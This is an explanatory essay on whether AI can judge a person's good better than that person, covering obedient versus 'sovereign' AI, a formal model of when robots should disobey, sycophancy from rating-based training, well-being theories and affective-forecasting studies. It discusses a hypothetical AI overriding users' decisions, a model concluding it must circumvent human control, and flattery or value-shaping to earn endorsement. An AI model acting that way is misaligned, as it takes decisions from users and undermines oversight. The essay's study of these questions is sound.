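# Can AI judge what is good for people better than they can? The evidence from language models

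## The question and the kinds of evidence

People ask language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for advice about jobs, relationships, health and moral problems. These models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. In several studies, people rated their advice as highly as advice from other people, including experts. Those ratings are relevant to the larger question of whether an AI can judge a person's good better than that person can. A person's good is what makes their life go well for them, as distinct from what they ask for at a given moment.

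OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example of a request that conflicts with the user's own priorities. A user writes that they are sick of their job and quitting tomorrow, and asks for help with a resignation letter. In earlier conversations, they told the assistant that their priorities were saving for a new home and keeping a stable income. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant simply writes the letter. It wants the assistant to warn first that quitting with no other income could delay the down payment, and then to offer some alternatives. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision.

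This case is easy because the objection comes from the user's own earlier words. It would be harder if the assistant also handled the user's email, and the user had heard the warning and still wanted the letter sent. Should the assistant send the letter if it has good reason to expect that the user will regret it within six months?

People do bring such decisions to AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people treat language models as authorities on personal matters, and its introduction gives the example "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, the researchers found that this kind of use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. They also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 volunteers, who were often unaware of how much they used AI this way and were unhappy about it when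 they saw the analysis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes users who sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

### Obedient and sovereign AI

An obedient AI does what its users ask, within set limits. A sovereign AI, which is hypothetical, acts on its own model of what is good for people, even against their stated wishes. The word "sovereign" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom distinguishes a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, from a sovereign, which acts autonomously to pursue objectives that may be long-range. His category is wider than the one used here, because it would include an AI that did an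 office job autonomously, whatever it thought about anyone's good.

An obedient AI helps users carry out their mistakes. If a user is wrong to resign tomorrow, it will still help write the resignation letter. A sovereign AI would prevent that mistake, but only by replacing the user's judgment with its own, which is also sometimes wrong.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turned this trade-off into mathematics. In their model a human gives orders to a robot, their word for any autonomous system. The human knows what they value and the robot does not, but the human is fallible: they usually order the better option and sometimes order a worse one. One robot carries out every order. Another treats the orders as clues to what the human values, forms an estimate, and does whatever is best by that estimate. The quantity of interest is the "autonomy advantage":

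Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)]

R is value measured by the human's own preferences, and E is the average over possible cases, so Δ is the robot's average gain over plain obedience. For an obedient robot, Δ is always zero. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that reasons correctly from a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and that blind obedience is the best policy only if the human never gives a wrong order.

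Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose that, by the user's own values, quitting tomorrow is worth 2 and waiting for another job is worth 5. An AI that knows this and holds the letter back gains 3 over obeying. Now suppose the job is also wrecking the user's health, which the user cares about a great deal but the AI's model leaves out. Counting health, waiting is worth −1. The AI still holds the letter back, and Δ is −3. Milli and colleagues call this a missing feature. They found that it makes a robot less obedient than it should be, and that the human may then be better off with a robot that just follows orders. Unnecessary features do less damage, because a robot with too many of them obeys more often and still outperforms blind obedience. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience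 in the meantime.

The theorem assumes that the robot has a correct model of the human, and the evidence would have to show whether any AI has one. It also assumes that people know what they value and go wrong only in acting on it. If people can also be mistaken about their own good, what counts as a mistake depends on the theory of a good life one uses.

Actual products are nearer the obedient end. OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, then the company's other rules, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal by themselves. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good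 for society would mean ruling on morality at a very broad level.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies more on the model's judgment. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and respect the user's right to decide matters within their own life. If Claude disagrees with the way a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concern, but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. A commenter on the forum post *Claude's new constitution* reported that several acquaintances consider OpenAI's approach safer, because a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it must get around human control for the greater good.

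So both companies let the model object but leave ordinary decisions to the user. They still have to choose how readily the model objects and how hard it presses, and the sensible choice depends on how well it judges what is good for the user.

### Training on human ratings

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, and so acquires its command of language and much of its knowledge. People then rate or compare its answers. The developer trains a second system, a preference model, to predict those judgments, and adjusts the language model until the preference model scores its answers highly. Sharma and colleagues describe this as the common method. Developers now add other material, including examples they generate from documents like the two above, but human feedback remains central.

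Training a model on people's ratings is known to risk making it sycophantic. People tend to like agreement, so the model can learn to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted. The ratings also mostly record what someone thinks of an answer soon after reading it, rather than how a decision such as resigning turned out half a year later.

A study that uses ratings to decide whether an AI gives good advice tests the model on something close to what its developer trained it to do. The friend or columnist it is compared with had no comparable training. A high score may mean that the model's advice is better or that the model was trained extensively to earn high scores, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

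### Better than whom, and at what

Claims that AI "beats humans" at advice often don't specify which humans. Some studies compare the AI with another individual, usually a stranger with no special training. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

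Other studies compare AI with an expert. Two research teams tested OpenAI's models against the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist, and raters judged the AI's advice to be as good as Appiah's or better, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that it is wrongheaded to trust the casual verdicts of online crowd workers over Appiah's long reflection. Marcus has a point, at least where the crowd workers are the only judges, because a high rating from non-experts doesn't by itself show that the AI's advice is as good as an expert's.

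Researchers can also compare an AI with a crowd, or use the crowd's judgment as the standard. For example, they may test whether an AI's moral verdict is closer to the average of a thousand people's verdicts than a typical individual's verdict is. An AI can do very well on this test and still be wrong about an unusual user, because the average gives little information about people far from it.

The remaining comparison, between the AI and the person whose life it is, is the one the question calls for. A researcher would ask the user and the AI to predict how the user will feel about having quit, then check later whose prediction was closer. Polls don't provide this comparison. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports an October 2026 poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. More than half of the adults who had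 turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family. But this compares AI with friends and family, not with the users' own judgment, and it includes only people who had chosen to ask an AI.

A second confusion is between giving good advice, predicting what a person will do, and predicting what will be good for them. An adviser can point out options a user had overlooked without knowing which one they will choose. A system that has learned a user's habits, including the bad ones, may correctly predict that the user will quit but be unable to predict whether quitting will be good for them. None of these skills gives an AI the right to decide. Someone may correctly predict that a friend's marriage will end in divorce and still have no right to stop the wedding. Sharma and colleagues go further and treat values as something each person must discover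 for themselves. On their view, even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs. One can reject that view and still accept that predicting well does not by itself give an AI the right to decide.

### Measures and yardsticks

Four technical terms recur in the research.

- A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. If an AI predicts every user's job satisfaction exactly two points too high, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is wrong.
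- A standardized effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of the scores. If AI advice averages 5.5 and human advice 5.0, with a spread of 1, the effect size is 0.5.
- A blind rating is a score from someone who does not know whether a person or an AI wrote the text, such as a reader who sees two unsigned replies to the user who wants to quit.
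- A randomized trial assigns people to groups by chance. For example, a coin toss decides which volunteers discuss a career problem with an AI, so that a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from who was in them.

Blinding matters because people already have attitudes about AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that most people would not prefer to take ethical advice from a computer, although they become more open to it once they see how good the advice can be.

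Research on AI and what is good for people uses five main yardsticks, or standards for counting a judgment as correct or better.

| Yardstick | What counts as success | In the resignation case |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | The AI predicts what a person reports about their values or feelings | The AI guesses how the user will score their job satisfaction |
| Fixed answer key | The AI picks the answer that the test's makers chose in advance | A test question describes a worker about to quit |
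| Blind ratings | Readers who do not know the author score the advice highly | Strangers compare the AI's reply with a columnist's |
| Agreement with a crowd | The AI's verdict comes close to that of many people | A thousand people vote on whether to quit |
| What happens afterwards | People who get the advice end up better off than people who do not | Researchers contact both groups months later |

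Only the last of these tracks what happens in people's lives, and even there the researcher has to choose what to measure. In an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. This is evidence that the advice influenced them, but finding out whether it did them any good requires a separate measurement.

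Many published comparisons tested models from 2023 to 2025, and stronger models are now in use. The Wharton School's experiment with Appiah's column, for example, dates from 2023 and tested GPT-4. When OpenAI later scored its models on how consistently they follow the Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These scores measure compliance with the company's own rules and are weak evidence of the quality of advice, but they show how much behaviour can change between models, and that the newest model does not always score highest. Each result therefore needs the model's name and date beside it. If an older model matched people in skill, its successors probably do too, and if it fell short, the gap may have closed. Sycophancy is harder to extrapolate because it depends on what the developer rewards.

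## What would make a judgment about someone's good correct

Suppose an AI advises a user to keep a job and the user resigns anyway. To say which of them judged the user's good correctly, we need a view of what a person's good consists in, and philosophers have never settled on one. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, sorted the candidates into three kinds of theory that are now the standard classification. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest. Desire theorists think it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. The theories often favour the same choice, since people mostly want friends and enjoy having them. But an outsider who claims to know better needs different evidence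 under each theory.

### Three theories of well-being

Hedonists judge how good a life is for someone by its pleasure and pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Jeremy Bentham's version, in which a pleasure adds more to a life the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. On this view, people can easily be wrong about their own good, because whether a choice is good for them usually depends on feelings they haven't had yet. Suppose an outsider predicts that a new job will make someone miserable, and that person takes it and records their mood several times a day. Those records are evidence for or against the prediction, but they are incomplete because they don't show how the person would have felt in the old job. A researcher has to estimate that, usually from similar people who didn't change jobs.

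Robert Nozick made the best-known case against hedonism by imagining a machine that gives its users any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it is real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. If he was right, an outsider who warned someone against the machine would be correct, even though that person would feel wonderful for the rest of their life and their diary would not reveal the mistake. Hedonists can reply that the intuition is unreliable, and the encyclopedia entry cautions against rejecting their theory after a quick look at this one thought experiment.

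Desire theorists can explain what is wrong with the machine: the person wanted to write a novel and didn't. But they have difficulty deciding which desires count. Counting only present desires gives the wrong answer in the encyclopedia's case of an adolescent who is so angry with his mother for keeping him from a nightclub that he holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. He would be better off putting the gun down. Adding up every desire over a lifetime also fails. Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an intense craving every morning, and then supplying the drug for life. The addict fulfils a very strong desire each day, which raises the total, although they never wanted the addiction and always regret it. An app that created a craving and then satisfied it would raise the total in the same way. Parfit finds it more plausible to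 count only global desires, which concern a person's life, or some part of it, as a whole.

On that version, an outsider can show that someone is choosing badly by pointing to the person's own settled aims. OpenAI's assistant does this when it reminds a user who wants to resign that they are saving for a home. But settled aims can rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and can now stay, or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of life outside, but his life might have gone better if he had left.

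Cases like this lead to informed-desire theories, which appeal to what people would want if they knew the facts. Railton gave the best-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He says that what is good for a person, A, is what A+ would want A to want, where A+ is A with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and no flaws in his reasoning about means. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains why this wording matters. A+ wouldn't want a map for himself because he knows every street in the city, but A is lost and needs one. So Railton asks what A+ would want if he were in A's actual position.

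Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink water. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, notes that Railton's theory makes such "objective interests" a matter of natural facts, independent of anyone's opinion. A doctor can therefore know them better than the patient does. A rough test of the doctor's judgment is to tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated and see whether he asks for water. The test is less useful if he still wants the milk, because he may not have taken the facts in, or the doctor may have misjudged what he cares about, and there is no fully informed Lonnie to ask.

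Another problem is that giving people something they would want only if they knew more fulfils no desire they actually have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Anyone who says it still benefits them has in effect adopted an objective list theory. This makes it harder for a sovereign AI to justify overriding people by appealing to what they would want if they knew more.

Objective list theorists accept that someone could know all the facts and still want the wrong thing. John Rawls's example is a brilliant mathematician who, even with full information, wants above all to count blades of grass. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his list of bad things includes being deceived and losing one's liberty or dignity. If such a theory is true, an outsider can be right about what is good for someone who never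 comes to agree. No observation can show that friendship belongs on the list, though evidence can show that a person lost friends by moving. The encyclopedia answers that hedonists and desire theorists also rely on reflective judgment in the end, which seems correct but doesn't help anyone who wants to check an AI's list.

Parfit ends by suggesting a possible compromise, in which a good life consists of worthwhile activities that the person also strongly wants to do. An outsider would then have to be right about both what is worthwhile and what the person wants. None of these theories settles who should decide. As the encyclopedia notes, someone could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with people who fall short of it.

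### Mill on who knows best

The classic defence of leaving people to judge for themselves is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that each person cares most about their own well-being, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. When society overrules someone about their own life, it must rely on "general presumptions". These may be false, and even true ones are likely to be misapplied to individual cases by people who see those cases only from outside. Mill had no objection to advice, even unwelcome advice. An AI assistant that argues against resigning but still writes the resignation letter would be consistent with his view.

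Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, found two separate arguments in Mill. The first is a factual claim that interference usually does more harm than good because outsiders know less than the person does. The second is that choosing for oneself is part of being an independent person, so a way of life has value because it is one's own, even if it is unwise. Evidence that an AI judges people's good accurately could weaken the first argument, but it would not affect the second.

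The argument from ignorance has had critics from the start. Dworkin quotes Mill's contemporary James Fitzjames Stephen, who saw no proof that most adults know and pursue their interests so well that compulsion could never help them. A century later, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill gave everyone the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires. Modern critics cite experiments. In a 2013 review of the philosopher Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* for The New York Review of Books, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed findings that people neglect the future, misjudge probabilities and are too optimistic about themselves. In one study, more than 80% of drivers thought they were safer and more skilful than the median driver. Conly argues that people may know their ends but often choose poor means to them, and that governments may then use compulsion.

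Conly's distinction is useful but hard for an outsider to apply. Sunstein objects that people who keep putting off a diet may not be failing at their goal, since they may care more about good meals than about losing weight. An adviser who assumes their goal is health would mistake a difference in values for an error in reasoning.

Mill himself limited the claim. In a passage from *Principles of Political Economy* that Dworkin quotes, he made an exception for irrevocable decisions about the distant future. He wrote that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds when that judgment rests on "actual, and especially on present, personal experience". On this account, the user who hates their job is a very good authority on how the job feels today, but a much weaker one on how unemployment will feel in March. An AI that has read a user's messages for years can draw on more than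 the general presumptions Mill had in mind, although it knows only what the user chose to type.

### What researchers measure instead

Researchers cannot measure a person's good directly, so they measure substitutes. Each substitute fits some theories of well-being better than others, and a developer or a model can do well on each one without giving better advice.

| Substitute | What it measures | How to game it | Theory it presupposes |
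|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' approval | How much readers like the advice | Flatter, sound warm, write fluently | Present desires, if the rater is the person advised; with strangers, a shared idea of a good life |
| Expert key | Match with answers that chosen experts gave | Learn the experts' habits | Usually an objective list, namely the experts' |
| Majority judgment | Match with what most people say | Give everyone the conventional answer | An objective list that the public draws up |
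| Later self-report | How people say they feel, or how satisfied they are | Pick a good moment to ask, or lower expectations | Hedonism for feelings; global desires for satisfaction with life |
| Endorsement on reflection | Whether the person approves after learning more and thinking it over | Select the facts they hear, or change their values | Informed desires |
| Consistency across rewordings | Whether the same facts get the same verdict | Always give the same answer | None |

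The measures used in studies of advice correspond only loosely to theories of what is good for a person, because few studies adopt one. Third-party raters, who score advice meant for someone else, react to the writing as well as the recommendation, and bear none of the consequences if the recommendation is wrong.

An answer key written by an expert reflects that expert's views. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, describe MedEthEx, an early system for medical ethics. For cases such as a patient refusing treatment, a professional ethicist scored each possible response on four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and marked one as correct. The system then worked out a rule that reproduced those choices and applied it to new cases. It needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists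 who disagreed. It also matters whose answers are in the keys of emotional-intelligence tests. A majority vote avoids choosing an expert, but pooling judgments cancels errors only if people tend to be right about that sort of question.

Unlike the other standards, consistency can be used only to show that a model's judgment is unreliable. If a model answers "go" when a question mentions being there for one's father and "stay" when it mentions giving up one's career, and the facts are identical, at least one answer is wrong. But a model that told everybody to stay in their job would be perfectly consistent, and that would be no reason to believe it.

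### A worked example

Ruth, an invented case, is 44 and has a secure job as a hospital pharmacist. Her father has Parkinson's disease and lives alone 400 miles away. She could resign and move near him, with savings for about a year and no job lined up, or she could stay, pay for some help and visit once a month. The scores below are also invented, and they include Ruth's own report from both lives, which no real study could have.

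| Yardstick | Go | Stay | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers rate a letter arguing for each choice (out of 7) | 5.8 | 5.1 | Go |
| Answer key by a panel of financial planners | Wrong | Right | Stay |
| Vote by 1,000 people | 430 | 570 | Stay |
| Ruth's satisfaction with life after six months (out of 10) | 5 | 7 | Stay |
| Ruth's satisfaction with life after three years (out of 10) | 8 | 6 | Go |
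| Ruth's endorsement on reflection | Very glad | Mildly glad | Go, if strength counts |
| An AI's advice over 20 rewordings | 3 | 17 | Stay |

The strangers prefer the letter that tells Ruth to go, while most of the 1,000 voters tell her to stay. Both results can be accurate, since people may find a letter about a father's last years moving and still think that resigning without another job is a mistake. A panel of nurses who care for Parkinson's patients might have written the opposite answer key. The two self-reports differ only in when Ruth gives them. At six months she is exhausted and worried about money. At three years her father has died, she has found work, and she is glad she had that time with him.

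On four of these seven measures, an AI that advised Ruth to stay would beat her own decision to go. But that count doesn't show which choice was better for her, because a researcher could change it by adding another panel or follow-up date. A hedonist would ignore most of the table and want to know her mood in every month of both lives. An objective list theorist would want to know how much a close relationship with a parent is worth compared with a career, which the table doesn't show.

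### Judging advice by later endorsement

Endorsement can fail as a yardstick even when nobody has advised Ruth, though it may seem the fairest of these because she does the judging. Parfit considers an evening on which he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Suppose he would never regret either choice. If a lack of regret proved a choice better, each evening would have been better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit avoids this by comparing how glad he would be about each choice. If he would be very glad to have read the play and only mildly glad to have gone out, reading gave him the better evening. Ruth's endorsement favours going only if we make the same comparison, which depends on how glad she would have been in a life she didn't lead.

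A harder case is a choice that changes the person making it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. One of Paul's main examples is having a first child, and another is becoming a vampire. All the vampires may report that they love it, but becoming vampires changed their preferences, so a human deciding whether to join them cannot tell how much weight to give their reports. Paul argues that people facing such a choice cannot assign a value to the outcome beforehand in the usual way, and can only ask whether they want to find out who they would become.

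Nursing a dying parent could plausibly be an experience of this kind. If so, Ruth loses much of the advantage Mill said she had, because she can't learn what the new life is like from her present feelings. An AI with records of thousands of carers might predict her satisfaction in three years better than she can. Paul would answer that Ruth can't learn from such averages what it would be like for her, and that if she let them settle the decision, she would give up choosing from her own point of view. Even an accurate prediction could leave open whether the later Ruth's standards should govern the present Ruth's choice.

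Philosophers and economists have studied a related problem called adaptive preferences, in which people adjust what they want to fit the options they have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a health survey taken in Bengal the year after the 1943 famine, in which far fewer widows than widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen took the answers as a sign that badly deprived people can stop complaining about their condition, or even noticing it, and not as evidence that the widows were healthier. If Ruth stays because she can't afford to move, she may decide in time that she never wanted to go.

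An outsider can misuse the idea of adaptive preferences, however. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, has argued that people are too quick to dismiss disabled people's reports that their lives go well as mere adaptation. If an adviser may dismiss every contented report this way, nothing the person says could show that the adviser is wrong. The adviser therefore needs an independent reason to distrust a particular report, such as medical records that contradict it.

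Advice makes this problem worse because it can change the values by which people later judge it. Suppose Ruth talks every evening for a year to an AI that emphasises family duty. She moves, and later fully endorses the decision. An AI that emphasised her career might have persuaded her to stay, and she might have endorsed that just as fully. Judged by her later endorsement, both AIs would have advised her equally well. Training a model to maximise later endorsement would therefore reward it both for giving good advice and for persuading people to adopt values that make its advice look good.

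Dworkin describes parental authority as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. But parents also shape the values the child will later use to judge those restrictions. An AI that a person consults daily for years can similarly shape how that person judges its advice.

Researchers can reduce the problem by recording what Ruth cares about before she gets any advice, and scoring the outcome by her old values as well as her new ones. If moving scores well on both, her endorsement is not just a product of the conversations. If the scores conflict, someone has to decide which values should take priority, and more data won't settle that.

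### The dispute over moral expertise

Because people change, we could instead ask an expert what is good for them. But Ruth's decision is partly moral, since it involves what she owes her father, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on moral questions.

Peter Singer, whom Schuster and Kilov quote, argues that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with neither the training nor the time. Expertise works this way in most subjects, and it would be surprising if careful thought made no difference in ethics.

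The opponents start from the fact that trained philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality itself. Some doubt that moral expertise exists. Others accept that it may exist but doubt that outsiders can identify who has it, a problem Schuster and Kilov trace to Michael Cholbi. They also draw on Sarah McGrath's work to contrast ethics with medicine. A biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous when two dermatologists disagree, but there is no comparable test for two ethicists who disagree about Ruth's duty to her father.

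Disagreement alone doesn't refute Singer, because two philosophers who reach opposite conclusions may both have reasoned better than most people would. The problem of recognition is more serious for AI. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, reports that people often use chatbots for moral guidance, mostly without telling anyone, and even see them as more trustworthy than human ethics experts. Richter worries that the chatbots' ethical assumptions are usually hidden, so a model that leans towards utilitarian answers could steer users who are unaware of that leaning. Sycophancy adds to the danger, because a chatbot that mostly agrees with people gives them little of the resistance they need to develop critical judgment.

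Non-experts can still check parts of an adviser's work. Ruth can tell whether an AI has her finances right, whether it has considered her father's wishes, and whether it contradicts itself. If it passes these checks, she has a reason to listen to its arguments, but not nearly enough reason to defer to its verdict. She is somewhat better placed to check its judgments about her own good than about her duties, at least if hedonism or a desire theory is true. Her later moods and regrets are then imperfect evidence of what was good for her, and an adviser can build up a record of predicting them. If an objective list theory is true, that record would show only how well the adviser predicts Ruth's reactions, and she would still have to decide whose list to trust.

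## How well people predict what will make them happy

An adviser's correct predictions of a person's moods show little until we know how well that person predicts them. An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how a future event will make them feel. To test these forecasts, researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and rate how happy they will be some time after it. They then compare those ratings with how happy the same people, or others who have been through the event, say they are afterward. Many of these studies have found an impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

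### Break-ups, tenure and an election

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, reported six studies, three of them about real-life events. For the first, they gave questionnaires to 571 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. For the second, assistant professors at the same university predicted their happiness in the years after winning or failing to win tenure, a permanent post. For the third, the researchers questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. All the ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

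| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, within the past two months | 3.89 (194 people) | 5.42 (36 people) |
| New relationship, up to six months old | 5.79 (334 people) | 5.91 (57 people) |
| No tenure, first five years | 3.42 (33 people) | 4.71 (7 people) |
| Tenure, first five years | 5.90 (33 people) | 5.24 (25 people) |
| Own candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |
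| Own candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |

The students who had never had a break-up rated their current happiness at 5.27 and expected a break-up to greatly reduce it, but students who had recently had one were about as happy as the first group. The professors overestimated how much pain or pleasure they would feel over the first five years after failing or succeeding, but their forecasts for the next five years were about right.

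The tenure result rests on seven people who had recently been denied tenure. In both university studies, different people made the forecasts and lived through the event. Some of the students who had been through a break-up had presumably ended the relationship themselves, and people who dread break-ups may avoid them. The election study was designed to remove that problem, because the same voters made the forecast and reported the outcome, and none of them could decide who won. Supporters of the losing candidate were still happier than they had expected. Relationships are harder to study this way, but Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) ran three studies of people entering or leaving one, including one that followed the same people over time, and also found their forecasts generally inaccurate.

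In their three real-life studies, Gilbert and colleagues found that people clearly overestimated how much bad events would affect them, but showed almost no such bias for good events. If that holds widely, people considering leaving a job or a marriage will tend to dread the loss too much while judging the possible gain about right.

None of these people were using their forecasts to decide anything, but home buyers make a real and expensive choice. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) compared buyers' predictions of their life satisfaction five years ahead with what they later reported. Moving into a home of their own was associated with higher satisfaction, but the buyers systematically overestimated the long-term gain. We can't tell from this how many would have kept renting if they had known.

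### Where the errors come from

One cause is focalism, which means that people think about the event and forget the rest of their lives. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win but overlook everything else that will be on their minds, such as work deadlines. In an earlier experiment, fans who first wrote out how they would spend the days after the game made less extreme forecasts, though still too extreme. The same error affects judgments about other people. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, describes a study in which Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups, thinking about the weather, expected Californians to be more satisfied.

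People also fail to foresee how well they will cope. Gilbert and colleagues call this immune neglect, comparing coping to an immune system that works without our noticing. Supporters of the losing candidate in Texas expected to think as badly of George W. Bush a month after his victory as they did on election day. By then they thought better of him, even though he had not yet taken office as governor. In a laboratory study, the researchers told students that either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians had put them in the worst of three personality types. A computer's verdict is easier to dismiss, but students who only imagined the bad news expected it to hurt equally from either source. In one study that the Happier Lives Institute cites, patients whose bowel surgery was reversible were less satisfied with life than patients whose surgery was permanent, perhaps because people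 adapt more readily to what they can't change.

A third cause is projection bias, in which people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. A user who decides to resign at the end of a terrible week may be assuming that every week will feel as bad.

People can fail to learn from these errors because they misremember how they felt. In another study from the same review, kidney patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 in the year after a transplant, but it rose by about 15. Afterwards they remembered their life before the operation as much worse than they had rated it at the time, so a patient could easily conclude that the forecast had been right.

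Finally, people can overlook facts about themselves. Tomlinson and colleagues measured anxious attachment, roughly how much someone worries about being rejected or abandoned by a partner. People with more anxious attachment were less happy once they were in a relationship, but they took almost no account of their anxiety when forecasting their happiness. An outsider with their questionnaire scores could, in principle, have corrected the forecasts. Focalism and immune neglect are even easier to correct for because they bias most people's forecasts in a known direction.

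### The dispute over the questions

Part of the bias may come from how researchers ask the question. In the usual study, participants imagine an event and answer "In general, how happy will you feel?" In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that people take this to mean how happy they will feel about the event. If so, the studies compare answers to two different questions, because researchers later ask participants how happy they are in general without mentioning the event.

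They tested this with 394 students before the 2008 US presidential election. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made no difference to the forecasts, but it made a large difference to what students reported after the election. Those who reported their happiness in general showed the usual bias, and their forecasts correlated with their reports at only 0.30. Among those who reported how they felt about Obama's victory, the bias disappeared and the correlation was 0.89. Some of that 0.89 must come from mixing Obama's and McCain's supporters, since anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have predicted most of the difference.

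In a follow-up, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the general question. Three quarters said it was about how they would feel when the election came to mind, and a quarter said it was about how they would feel for most of the day. In another experiment, the researchers clarified the question by first asking students how they would feel about an exam grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. The students' predictions of their general happiness then became less extreme and more accurate.

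Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with nearly 10,000 participants. People had overestimated their feelings by a large standardized effect size of 0.80 when researchers asked about happiness in general after a delay. The effect size was 0.37 when researchers asked about the event itself after a delay, and about zero when they asked about it immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that their critics had left out contrary studies, used a faulty classification, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. With Wilson and Gilbert's corrections, the two smaller figures rose to about 0.5. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues rejected most of the corrections and pointed out that even with them, the bias was larger for happiness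 in general after a delay.

One disputed point was whether a question asked a couple of minutes after an event still counts as immediate. Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment to test this. People who had read only a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings straight after the article averaged 4.33, which was not reliably lower. Those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93, so the predictions were roughly right for feelings straight after reading but much too high for feelings after the video.

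Later work is consistent with this. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, followed 643 students who were waiting for an exam grade and 706 US citizens through the 2016 presidential election. People were better at predicting how intense their emotion about the event would be than how often they would feel it or how it would affect their mood. The error about mood grew as time passed. People sometimes underestimate their future feelings too. For example, Lench and colleagues mention that people enjoy talking to a stranger more than they expect.

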